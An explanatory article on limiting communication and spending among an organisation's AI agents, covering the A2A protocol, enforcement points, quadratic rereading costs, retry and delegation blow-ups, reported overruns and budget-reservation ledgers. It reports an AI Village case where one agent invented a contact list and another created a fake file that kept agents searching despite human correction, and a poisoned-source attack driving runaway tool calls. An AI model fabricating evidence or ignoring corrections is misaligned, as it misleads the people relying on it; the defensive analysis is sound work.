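# Guardrails for communication between AI agents in organisations: spending caps, rate limits and messaging rules

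## What agents send one another and why organisations limit it

Guardrails for communication between AI agents limit what an organisation's agents may start, spend, agree to and send one another. They include spending caps, rate limits, rules on which agents may contact which, and automatic stops. An agent can pass a request to another agent, receive a result and act on it within seconds, often with no person reading the exchange. Each step costs money and can change what the other agents do next.

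An agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions towards a goal without approval at each step. The model plans a step, and the surrounding software carries it out, for example by searching a database or sending an email. The software then returns the outcome to the model, which plans the next step. Two or more agents whose actions depend on one another's outputs form a multi-agent system. In many such systems, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns work to agents and collects their results. An agent may also start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task.

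A run consists of every language model call, tool call (such as a database query) and message used for one task, across all the agents involved. Model providers bill by the token, a short chunk of text. A task that looks cheap in any single agent's record may be expensive when the tokens are totalled for the whole run.

The running example here is an invented purchasing department with one orchestrator and eleven other agents. One takes requests from staff, one checks stock and one checks budgets. Two look for suppliers and compare prices. Three negotiate with suppliers' agents. One reads contract terms, one places orders and one matches invoices to deliveries. When a member of staff asks for forty laptops, the orchestrator hands out parts of the job and combines the answers.

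Few organisations run anything so elaborate yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026 among the insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups consulted. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents in parallel. Parts of the purchasing example do exist, however. The same study notes that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, within set parameters.

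### Messages, delegated tasks and shared files

Agents affect one another in three ways. The simplest is a direct message, such as the stock agent reporting that there are six laptops in the cupboard. The second is delegation, in which one agent gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. When an orchestrator tells a negotiator to get a price for forty laptops, it also authorises the negotiator to speak for the department.

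Agents also affect one another through shared files and services, the easiest route to overlook. Office agents that serve different employees can interact through a shared calendar or document even if nobody meant to connect them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to find the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that came across the file then took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, for more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. A rule that covered only messages would not have applied to the file, which kept the search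 going.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol settles

Agents from different companies need a common format to exchange messages and tasks. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a widely backed open standard for this. Google published it in April 2025, and the current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after several such standards, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) claims production use in supply chains, finance and insurance. That is a press release, and an organisation can support a standard without running agents on it, so the claim does not contradict the consultations in Australia.

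Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects:

- An Agent Card is a file, usually at a fixed web address, that gives an agent's name, its skills, the addresses at which it accepts requests and the credentials a caller needs.
- A Task is the unit of work. It has an identifier, a history and a state, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed.
- A Message carries text, files or structured data.
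- An Artifact is whatever the task produced.

One of the department's negotiators would fetch a supplier's card, open a task asking for a quotation, answer any questions and collect the quotation as an artifact. A2A treats each agent as opaque to the others, so the negotiator would not see the model, tools, memory or plan of the supplier's agent. The department therefore cannot see how many sub-agents that agent has started or what instructions it is following.

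The protocol specifies much less about limits. Under the A2A specification, an agent that receives requests must check authorisation on every one and show callers only the tasks they may see. Each agent's operator defines who may see or do what. The specification recommends rate limits, limits on message size and monitoring for unusually rapid task creation, but requires none of them, so an agent with no rate limit can still comply. It also gives no figure for the recommended rate limit. A caller may ask to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed, so the department cannot count on a supplier's agent to stop when told.

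A2A also leaves budgets to the organisation. Ghumare describes a task as having an identifier, a context, a state, a history and artifacts, none of which caps its cost. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a further field for custom data. Two organisations could agree to write a budget there, but both would have to build agents that obey it. Ghumare also points out that the protocol does not cover payment, which separate standards handle. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon report finding that A2A does not carry the identity of the person on whose behalf an agent is asking. A purchasing department that wants to charge each run to the team that requested it has to add that information itself.

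### Cost and unwanted coordination

Organisations limit messages between agents to contain costs and unwanted coordination. An organisation pays for what its agents write and again for what they read, and in a group the total can grow much faster than the number of agents. Unwanted coordination includes agents reinforcing one another's mistakes, starting further agents without need and, where suppliers are involved, colluding, which means cooperating when their task or the law requires them to act independently. The two problems often occur together, as in the AI Village, where agents used up days of computing because of a false belief they shared.

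Choosing each agent carefully does not remove either harm, partly because small error rates compound. Suppose eight agents handle the laptop order in turn, each gets its part right 98 times in 100, and none catches another's mistake. The whole order then comes out right with probability 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, so roughly one order in seven goes wrong. Assuming that agents never catch each other's mistakes is pessimistic but not unreasonable. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic), in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

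Adding a checker helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two agents may therefore provide little more evidence than one agent's answer. Language models also tend to move towards the view their peers appear to hold, so a discussion between agents is a weak test of the answer they reach.

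A group of agents can fail even when none of them has produced anything false. In an example that Reid and colleagues construct, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure city. The booking agent fills the gap with assumptions that are usually right and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A structured handoff (a form with required fields) would have exposed the omission. Similarly, two agents in the purchasing department could read the same stock sheet, both see a shortage and each request forty laptops before the other's request appeared, and testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

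It is uncertain how much of the trouble in real systems comes from interaction between agents. In a study cited by Reid and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly one in three failures to miscoordination between agents. If that figure is right, most failures have other causes, so improving individual agents is still worthwhile. Better agents also make fewer errors that could spread to others.

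### Who controls the agents on the other side

The limits an organisation can impose depend on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

In the first, called singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. This applies to the department's twelve agents when they deal only with each other. The organisation can set the format of every message, cap the number of sub-agents, log each step, and shut down the orchestrator and everything it started. It keeps this authority even if it bought the agents from a vendor, so any failure to limit the traffic is its own.

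Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules that they have negotiated or that a marketplace operator has set. Suppose two of the department's negotiators deal with suppliers that have signed such an agreement. The department can still cap its own agents as it likes, but it can limit a supplier's agents only as far as the agreement allows. The government summary *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) gives examples of what an agreement might contain: a duty to share monitoring data, and circuit breakers that automatically halt traffic when prices across the participants start moving together. No single participant could run the circuit breakers, because none sees everyone's prices.

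The third negotiator, which looks for quotations from any agent on the internet, works in an open environment with no common authority. The purchasing department can restrict the agent to few tools, narrow goals and little permission to commit to anything, or let it deal only with agents that demonstrably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on registers of agent identities and on reputation systems, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources concedes are not widely established. Without them, one operator can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, so three competing quotations for the laptops might all come from the same seller. For most purchasing departments today, restricting the agent is the realistic choice.

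A system's setting can change without any decision by its owner. If a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent, the department's negotiator becomes part of a larger multi-agent system, half of which the department does not control. For this reason, Reid and colleagues warn against classing customer-facing and supplier-facing systems as internal. Their framework maps who can act on which risk, but it does not measure how well the controls work.

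### Where an organisation can enforce a limit

An organisation can place a limit at five points in the systems it controls. These points differ in what a limit can count and in what gets past it.

| Enforcement point | Example in the purchasing department | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (the written instructions the model receives) | An instruction to a negotiator to spend no more than $20 on model use | A misreading, a long exchange in which the model loses track of the instruction, or a supplier's message that contradicts it |
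| Agent code | A counter in the negotiator's program that ends the loop after thirty steps | A second copy or a sub-agent whose own counter starts at zero |
| Gateway (a service that all model calls or agent messages must pass through) | A refusal of any call once the run has reached its limit | Calls that take another route |
| Model provider | A limit on the account from which the agents call the model | Spending on other providers, paid tools and the purchases themselves |
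| Payment service | A limit on the card or account that the ordering agent uses | Model bills, and commitments that involve no immediate payment |

A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The model usually does, but nothing forces it to, and the limit is just one piece of text alongside the task, the results so far and whatever the supplier's agent has just sent. A counter in the agent's code is more reliable because ordinary software does the counting. However, it counts only what happens in its own program, and an agent with permission to edit files might be able to change it.

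The gateway, the model provider and the payment service each track usage outside the agent. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a company that sells gateways, describes the usual sequence: the gateway authenticates the caller, checks that the request matches the caller's account, applies the rate and access rules, and only then forwards the request. If the run is over its limit, the gateway does not forward the call, whatever the model has written. This applies equally to an agent that has misread its instructions and one that a supplier's agent has persuaded to continue. Limits set outside the agent also remain in force if the orchestrator stops. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-level ceilings on the number of sub-agents, call rates and resource use, partly because sub-agents can keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them.

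An organisation can enforce these limits with its existing gateway, because A2A treats a remote agent as an ordinary web application. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends putting a gateway in front of agents that outsiders can reach. The limits work only if agents cannot bypass the gateway, so the gateway must keep the credentials for the model provider. No agent may have permission to change the limits.

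A gateway that counts calls and money does not measure whether the work is worth doing. It cuts off a productive negotiation at the same limit as a pointless loop. It also lets through a message that costs a fraction of a cent, even if in it a negotiating agent discloses the highest price its department would pay.

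## How exchanges between agents run up costs

A single call to a language model usually costs cents. Exchanges between agents become expensive when the agents repeat such calls, read a longer record of the exchange before each one, or start further agents that do the same. This can happen even when every agent follows its instructions and every call succeeds, so monitoring that shows only errors and crashes would miss it.

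### Two agents that keep answering each other

Suppose an agent that compares prices sends its findings to an agent that reads contract terms. The contract agent asks whether the price includes delivery. The comparison agent adds a paragraph on delivery, which raises a question about who insures the goods, and the next answer raises another. The comparison agent has instructions to answer queries, and the contract agent has instructions to query anything incomplete. Neither is allowed to end the exchange, and no program counts the messages. Two clerks would eventually give up or ask a manager, but a model will normally answer any question it receives, however long the exchange has run.

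Repetition is a common failure in multi-agent systems. Cemri and colleagues labelled the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs across seven systems and frameworks. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), which summarises the results, reports that step repetition was the most common failure, at 15.7%, and gives 12.4% for agents that did not recognise when to stop. These percentages do not measure the money lost, since a repeated step may waste a cent or begin a loop that runs all week.

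A simpler loop needs only one agent and a mailbox. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, access to chat servers and almost unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make them fail. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered because the instruction didn't specify when to stop. The researchers first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages. Their case studies also include action loops and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

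The study shows that such loops occur, but not how often. Its participants were looking for failures, and the set-up did not follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the open-source software the agents ran on. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to work alone.

### Retries of a failing step

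Retrying makes sense when a fault is brief, such as a database that is busy for a second. It becomes costly when the fault is permanent, and more so when several layers each retry. Suppose the orchestrator assigns a failing stock check up to three times, the stock agent tries each query three times, and the program that connects it to the database makes three attempts each time. One broken query then leads to 27 attempts (3 × 3 × 3). If the query goes to a paid service, the department pays for all 27, although every layer kept to its limit of three.

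An agent's retries cost more than those of ordinary software, which repeats the same call. After an error, the model often writes a new version of the request and perhaps a new plan, so the organisation pays for the reasoning as well as the call. The error message also stays in the conversation, and the agent rereads it on every later attempt.

### Rereading the conversation at every turn

A language model retains nothing from earlier calls, so the software around an agent usually sends the whole conversation again with each new call. The organisation pays for all of it as input every time, which means a long exchange costs much more than it would if each message were billed only once.

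The cost is easy to derive. Let two agents take turns and write n messages in all, each m tokens long. The author of the first message has no history to read. The author of the second reads m tokens, the author of the third reads 2m, and the author of the last reads (n − 1)m. The total input is therefore

m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = m·n(n − 1)/2.

If agents process all the earlier messages each time they write a new one, an exchange of n messages of m tokens each uses m·n(n − 1)/2 input tokens but only m·n output tokens. With 200 messages of 500 tokens each (somewhat under 400 English words), that is 500 × 200 × 199 / 2 = 9.95 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs $39.80 and the output $2.00. Doubling the exchange to 400 messages roughly quadruples the bill.

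| Messages | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 million | $2.95 | $0.92 |
| 100 | 2.48 million | $10.90 | $2.34 |
| 200 | 9.95 million | $41.80 | $6.69 |
| 400 | 39.90 million | $163.60 | $21.39 |

The prices are round figures for illustration, and real ones vary widely between models. The sample code in Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* uses $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. At those prices, the exchange of 200 messages would cost about $31. A cheaper model lowers every row in the same proportion, but costs still grow in the same way.

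The last column shows the effect of caching. Many providers keep a processed copy of text that a model has recently read and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. The column assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. The full price then applies only to the two messages added since the agent's previous call. Caching cuts the cost of 200 messages by 84%. However, the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of messages, and going from 200 to 400 messages more than triples the bill.

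The discount is also easy to lose. The new call has to match the cached text from the first word, so putting the current time at the top of every prompt means paying full price each time. Providers discard cached text after a while, so slow exchanges can lose the discount too. Some providers also charge extra to store the text, which the table doesn't include.

The calculation also assumes one model call per message, although an agent may make several while it consults tools. It assumes that the software never shortens the history, which reaches 199,500 tokens by the last of 400 messages. If the software trims the history at a fixed length, the cost per message stops rising but stays at its highest level.

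The formula also leaves out standing instructions, which add a fixed amount to every call. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had files on their personality, tools and user included in every turn. By default, OpenClaw also wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. With 10,000 tokens of standing text, an agent that found nothing to do would still read 480,000 tokens a day, which would cost $1.92 at the prices above.

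Costs rise more steeply than in the table in an example from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes OWASP's figures of roughly $0.001 for a turn at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. Under the assumptions used here, the hundredth message costs about $0.21. Tools that return long documents could account for the difference, because each document is added to the history, which the agent rereads every turn. OWASP points out that no single request in its example looks excessive, so a limit on individual requests would not catch the high total cost.

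Ordinary exchanges are probably short enough to keep the cost of rereading low. Under the formula, an exchange of n messages has (n − 1)/2 times as much input as output, or about 100 times as much for 200 messages. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI*, a vendor's blog post, cites a 2026 Concordia University study that measured a ratio of only 2 to 1, which the formula gives for five messages. The comparison is rough because real agents trim, summarise and cache, but it suggests that rereading becomes a serious expense mainly when an exchange fails to end.

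### Agents that start further agents

A loop takes time to become expensive, whereas delegation can multiply the number of agents within minutes. Suppose the orchestrator starts five sub-agents to look for laptops, each of those starts five more, and each of these again starts five. The total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

If every agent starts b sub-agents, down to d levels below the orchestrator, there are (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) agents in total. With five sub-agents each, three levels produce 156 agents and four produce 781. If each agent uses 50 cents' worth of tokens, three levels cost $78 and four cost about $390. A limit of five sub-agents per agent would not prevent this growth, because no agent exceeds it.

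The calculation assumes that every agent delegates as much as it can, which few tasks call for. In this scenario, most of the money goes to the bottom level, which has 125 of the 156 agents (80%). Delegation also adds to the amount agents read. If each sub-agent receives a copy of a 10,000-token brief, the 155 sub-agents read 1.55 million tokens before they do any work, which costs $6.20. The agents that delegated the work then have to read the replies.

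An outsider can set off this kind of growth. SC Media describes a simulation in which the security company Forcepoint gave a research agent a poisoned source that returned more "related topics" every time the agent consulted it. The agent followed them up, as its instructions required, and made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent, with limits on calls and depth and an automatic stop, made one call for $0.02. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call maximum and the price per call for the demonstration, so the $10 is a poor guide to a real bill. The calls also came from one agent rather than a tree of sub-agents, and Forcepoint has not seen such an attack in practice. An attack of this kind is still plausible for the purchasing department, because two of its agents read suppliers' web pages all day.

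### What Khan's catalogue of overruns shows

Public bug reports offer the broadest evidence that these mechanisms cost users money. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and April 2026. Khan is an independent researcher who also built and tested a budgeting tool.

Khan selected projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, that at least 1,000 users had starred. Each project also had to offer a budget or token limit, or have a report whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These are the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

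Retry loops are the most common mechanism, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 concern costs that users could not see properly, and 13 concern growth in the text that agents read. Delegation fan-out, in which several agents draw on one budget, accounts for 11. These counts include feature requests as well as overruns, and many of the entries involve a single agent.

The grouping by mechanism is also uncertain, and Khan calls it exploratory. Khan had a second person sort the entries independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The paper's headline kappa of 0.837 is for different labels, which separate fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments and feature requests. Those labels do not map directly onto the split that yields 63 confirmed overruns, so the count of 63 depends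 partly on Khan's own judgement.

Most of the documented sums are small. The largest reported loss, about $2,150 from one user, accounts for much of the catalogue's total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the step that condenses long conversations to save tokens got stuck in a loop. In another project, the component that keeps notes on an agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call.

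Khan's catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects that different teams built independently. Their frequency can't be estimated from it, because Khan selected projects and reports partly for signs of overspending and had no count of the runs that went well. This selection also makes it unsurprising that Khan found no case where an overrun was prevented before a user had paid for it, since people rarely file bug reports when they haven't lost money.

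Khan checked whether the search terms had produced the pattern by examining a separate set of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without cost-related words. Twelve had qualifying reports, and the main mechanisms appeared again. One person did all the coding for that check, and 12 out of 20 is not a failure rate, because a project with one complaint counts the same as a project with fifty. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but this does not show that the problem is getting worse, because the use of agents also grew. The catalogue may also miss the largest losses, because it excludes closed commercial platforms and companies often record such incidents only in their internal systems.

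### The $47,000 loop

The best-known overrun between agents is more than twenty times as large as any loss in Khan's catalogue, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The first account is *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, by the engineer Teja Kusireddy on the site Towards AI, according to the source list in RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*. Goryachev dates a report by the news site Tech Startups to 14 November 2025, and newsletters and developers' blogs have retold the story since.

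In the story, four agents helped users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the two kept exchanging requests for eleven days before anyone noticed. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a summary of the account, gives the weekly bills for model use as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400.

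Those four sums total $25,658, which leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained. Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing but gives no source. That explanation looks doubtful because, according to ZenML's summary, the far more elaborate infrastructure the company built afterwards cost about $800 a month.

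An eleven-day loop also cannot account for four weeks of rising bills. If the team stopped the loop at the end of the fourth week, it began in the middle of the third, when weekly spending had already risen sevenfold for some other reason.

Two agents could in principle have spent $47,000 in eleven days. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply to a 200,000-token history costs $0.81. Reaching $47,000 would take about 58,000 such replies, or one every 16 seconds for all eleven days. With a 20,000-token history, the agents would have had to reply about every two seconds, which is too fast for two agents taking turns to write 500 tokens each. Either the histories were very long, several conversations looped at once, or the loop did not cause the whole bill.

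Retellings add details missing from the first account. In Anhaia's version, a verifying agent repeatedly asks an analysing agent to clarify section 3.2 of its work, though Anhaia notes that the original mentions only "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a popular toolkit for building agents). Okodi gives the agents similar roles but admits that the names are illustrative and that the dialogue is based on how such systems typically fail. The condensed republication by Data Party THU, in *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, contains neither the roles nor the dialogue. The versions also differ on whether the team discovered the loop on a dashboard or an invoice.

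Several of the people telling the story had a commercial interest in it. Kusireddy's company, GetOnStack, was developing a platform to prevent such losses, and ZenML warns that the account is also a product pitch. Okodi is building a monitoring product. These interests don't make the story false, and the mechanism is credible, but all the versions go back to one person, and none adds an invoice or a second witness. The case is fair evidence that a loop can run unnoticed for days, but it doesn't reliably show how much a loop costs.

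The account also describes agents that ran up costs without a loop, by loading entire sets of documentation for every request. Each request used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and the daily cost was $1,350 instead of $30. These figures are at least consistent with each other, since both are 45 times the expected value.

### The $50,000 ledger case

A more authoritative source, the report *AI Risk and Resilience* by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a second large bill. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 "high-cost API calls" (paid requests to other software) in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, according to Help Net Security's article on the case study, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (September 2026).

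Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, reports that a global financial-services provider had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help. No attacker was involved. The agent could write directly to the billing databases, which helps explain how a formatting problem could reach live transactions.

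The case involved a single agent that retried a failing step, so limits on messages between agents would not have affected it, although it is often told alongside the $47,000 loop. Mandiant investigates security incidents and draws on its own observations, so its account carries more weight than one from a founder whose product solves the problem described. But the affected company remains anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the bill.

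The agent averaged more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. At $4 per million input tokens, $3.33 pays for a call that reads about 830,000 tokens, and no model reads that much in a quarter of a second. The agent probably ran many calls in parallel, or spent much of the money on services other than a language model. The news accounts do not break down the charges.

Such overruns go unnoticed partly because billing data arrives late. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud logs a model call within minutes, while the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. With that delay, a spending alert would have reached the financial-services provider long after its agent had made the 15,000 calls, but it could have ended an eleven-day loop on the second day.

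## Setting and enforcing a spending cap

A spending cap refuses further paid calls once a run, a team or an account has used up a set amount. An organisation sets one up in five steps:

1. Attribute every call to a run and to an owner who answers for its cost.
2. Choose what the cap applies to: a call, an agent, a run, a team or a month.
3. Set the amount from the measured cost of normal runs.
4. Decide what happens when a run reaches the limit.
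5. Place a second cap at the model provider, in case calls get past the first.

### Alerts and caps

A setting labelled as a limit may only send a notification. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Spend limits*, a spend alert notifies someone when monthly costs reach a chosen amount but does not stop calls. A hard limit makes further calls fail, either for the whole organisation or for one project. Entering a monthly amount does not create a hard limit until an administrator also switches on enforcement.

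The way these settings work can change. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that support staff had confirmed that project limits no longer blocked anything and only sent notifications, contrary to the documentation at the time. This is one customer's account, and the current guide describes hard limits for projects. Still, it takes only minutes to set a one-dollar limit on a spare project and check that calls fail once it is reached.

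Anthropic divides a customer's account into workspaces, one for each team or use. Administrators set a workspace's monthly limit and its email notification separately, according to the company's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*. A workspace without its own limit uses the organisation's limit. Mistral's workspaces have no monthly cap until someone sets one, according to its *Manage Workspace usage and limits*.

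An alert suits costs that rise slowly over weeks, but someone has to read it. A loop that starts on Friday evening may run until Monday before anyone opens the email.

### Attributing calls to a run and an owner

When an employee asks for forty laptops, the program that starts the orchestrator creates a run identifier. Every model call, tool call and message for that order carries the identifier, including those of sub-agents. The record also names an owner, such as the team that wants the laptops. Without these labels, twelve agents that share one account produce a single spending total, and nobody can tell which order the spending came from.

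Microsoft built a cost-control system called TokenOps around this idea. A thin layer of code around each call records which run, agent and step the call belongs to. A person can then view the cost of a run as a tree, with a figure for each agent and call.

The run identifier has to be passed on whenever one program hands work to another. A run may use several account keys, model providers and agents on different machines, and if the identifier is missing at any point, part of the cost can't be attributed. Under A2A, the department has to add the identifier to its agents' messages itself.

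Ordinary software should issue the identifier, because an agent that could create its own would get a new budget with each one. For the same reason, the gateway should refuse any call without a valid identifier.

### Choosing what to cap

Each unit bounds one kind of loss and leaves another open.

| Cap on | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A call | An oversized prompt or reply | A loop of cheap calls |
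| An agent | One agent that loops alone | Sub-agents with counters of their own |
| A run | Everything spent on one task | A fault that keeps starting new runs |
| A team, per day | Many faulty runs together | The difference between faulty and useful runs, since both stop |
| An organisation, per month | The total bill | A single run that uses up the month |

Monthly caps are the easiest to set because the providers offer them. Suppose the purchasing department has a monthly cap of $3,000, and on the third of the month an agent starts spending as fast as the one in Mandiant's ledger case, which ran up $50,000 in less than an hour. The agent would reach the cap in under four minutes. The cap would limit the loss to about $3,000, as intended, but it would also stop the department's other agents until the next month or until someone raised the limit.

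OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse calls during the month, soon after spending reaches a hard limit. Microsoft therefore overstates the problem when it objects that a monthly cap acts on a total known only after the run that overspent has finished. In the same article, Microsoft argues more convincingly that gateways usually count spending by account key, while a task spends money through every key, provider and program it uses. The gateway treats these calls as unrelated requests, so none of its limits covers the whole task.

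In Microsoft's comparison, the gateways LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare limit spending by units such as the key, user, team or project, and only TokenOps limits it by run. The difference may be smaller, because the article's reference list describes LiteLLM documentation on budgets for agent sessions. A buyer should check the current product.

A cap on each run does not limit total spending across runs. If the agent that checks stock reports the same shortage every ten minutes, and each report opens a new order, every order stays within its cap while the total keeps rising. A daily cap on the department limits that total.

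### Setting the amount

Published figures are little help in setting a cap. In its instructions for an agent that works in Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic says it publishes no guidance on the cost per task. It advises customers to choose a limit they can tolerate for the first month, watch the costs and adjust the limit.

The department can set a better cap if it records what its runs cost before enforcing one. Suppose it handles 100 orders a working day, and a month of records shows a median cost of $0.60 per run, an average of $0.80 and a 99th percentile of $3.00 (only one run in a hundred cost more). The most expensive run that produced a useful result cost $4.20.

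A cap of $3.00 would stop about one useful order a day, or five a week, and waste roughly $15 of completed work a week. A cap of $6.00 would have stopped none of them, but would let each runaway cost $3.00 more. With one runaway a week, the higher cap is cheaper because ordinary expensive runs are more common than runaways. With ten runaways a week, the lower cap would be cheaper on these figures, although fixing the fault would be better than either.

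A daily cap limits how many runs can overspend on the same day. Normal spending is about $80 a day, so a $200 cap would stop the department's runs once somewhat more than twenty had each reached $6.00.

The measurements are useful only if the runs are comparable. A stock check and a three-week negotiation need different caps, and known runaway runs should not count as normal. A new model or a lost caching discount changes the whole distribution of costs, so the department has to measure again after either.

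### Three sub-agents and one balance

Caps often fail when several agents spend from one budget at the same time. Suppose an order has $10 left, and the orchestrator starts three sub-agents, each with a job that costs $6. All three check the balance at the same moment, find enough for their own job and begin. They deduct their costs only when they finish, by which time they have spent $18 and put the order $8 over its cap. Programmers call this a race, because the outcome depends on which program acts first.

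Microsoft found a related fault in its own test system. A research agent passed its findings to a summarising agent in a separate process, and each agent kept its own count of what the run had spent. Both counts began at zero, so a run with a $2 cap could spend up to $4, even if the agents worked at different times. Microsoft fixed the fault by moving the count into one shared ledger.

The three sub-agents above were already reading the same balance, so a shared ledger alone does not prevent the race. Checking the ledger before every call instead of once per job does reduce the overshoot. With three agents and calls that cost at most ten cents each, the run can exceed its cap by no more than 20 cents, because only the other two agents can have an unrecorded call under way when the last check succeeds. With 200 agents, the maximum overshoot is $19.90.

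**Reservation** removes the race. Before each call, the ledger sets aside the most that the call could cost. Let B be the cap, S the amount already spent, R the total of all current reservations and r the highest possible cost of the new call. The ledger admits the call only if

S + R + r ≤ B.

The ledger must check this condition and add r to R in one step that no other program can interrupt, usually by using a lock. In the example, the first sub-agent reserves $6. The second request would bring the total to $12, so the ledger refuses it, and the third for the same reason. One job goes ahead, and the orchestrator has $4 left for something smaller.

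**Settlement** happens when the call returns, and the ledger replaces the reservation with the actual cost. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and a limit of 2,000 output tokens needs a reservation of $0.12. If the reply is only 500 tokens, the call costs $0.09 and the other $0.03 becomes available again.

The orchestrator can also split the budget. If it gives three sub-agents $3.33 each, they can track their spending separately without exceeding $10 in total. But none of them can afford a $6 job, so the orchestrator would do better to give $6 to one and $4 to another. Sub-agents should return unspent money when they finish so that others can use it.

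*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes budgets that can be split repeatedly down a tree of agents. The limits that an agent passes to a sub-agent can stay the same or become tighter, but never looser. The design also covers a crash between reservation and settlement. If a call went out and no answer came back, the software marks the outcome as unknown, rather than assuming that the call never happened or sending it again without checking. For a budget, the safe course is to keep the reservation until the provider's records show what the call cost.

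To avoid delaying calls, Microsoft's TokenOps by default checks a local copy of the run's total and updates the shared ledger just after each call. This means another agent can briefly act on an outdated total. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which is slower because each check has to cross the network. Most departments could accept the default for calls that cost ten cents, but not for one that costs $6.

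### How reservation performed in Khan's experiments

The most detailed tests of these mechanisms are in a preprint by Khan, an independent researcher who was testing their own tool.

In the main experiment, Khan had three sub-agents simultaneously call Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the software's advance estimate was 31. The table gives all amounts in thousandths of a cent.

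| Arrangement | Cap | Sub-agents admitted | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | None | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

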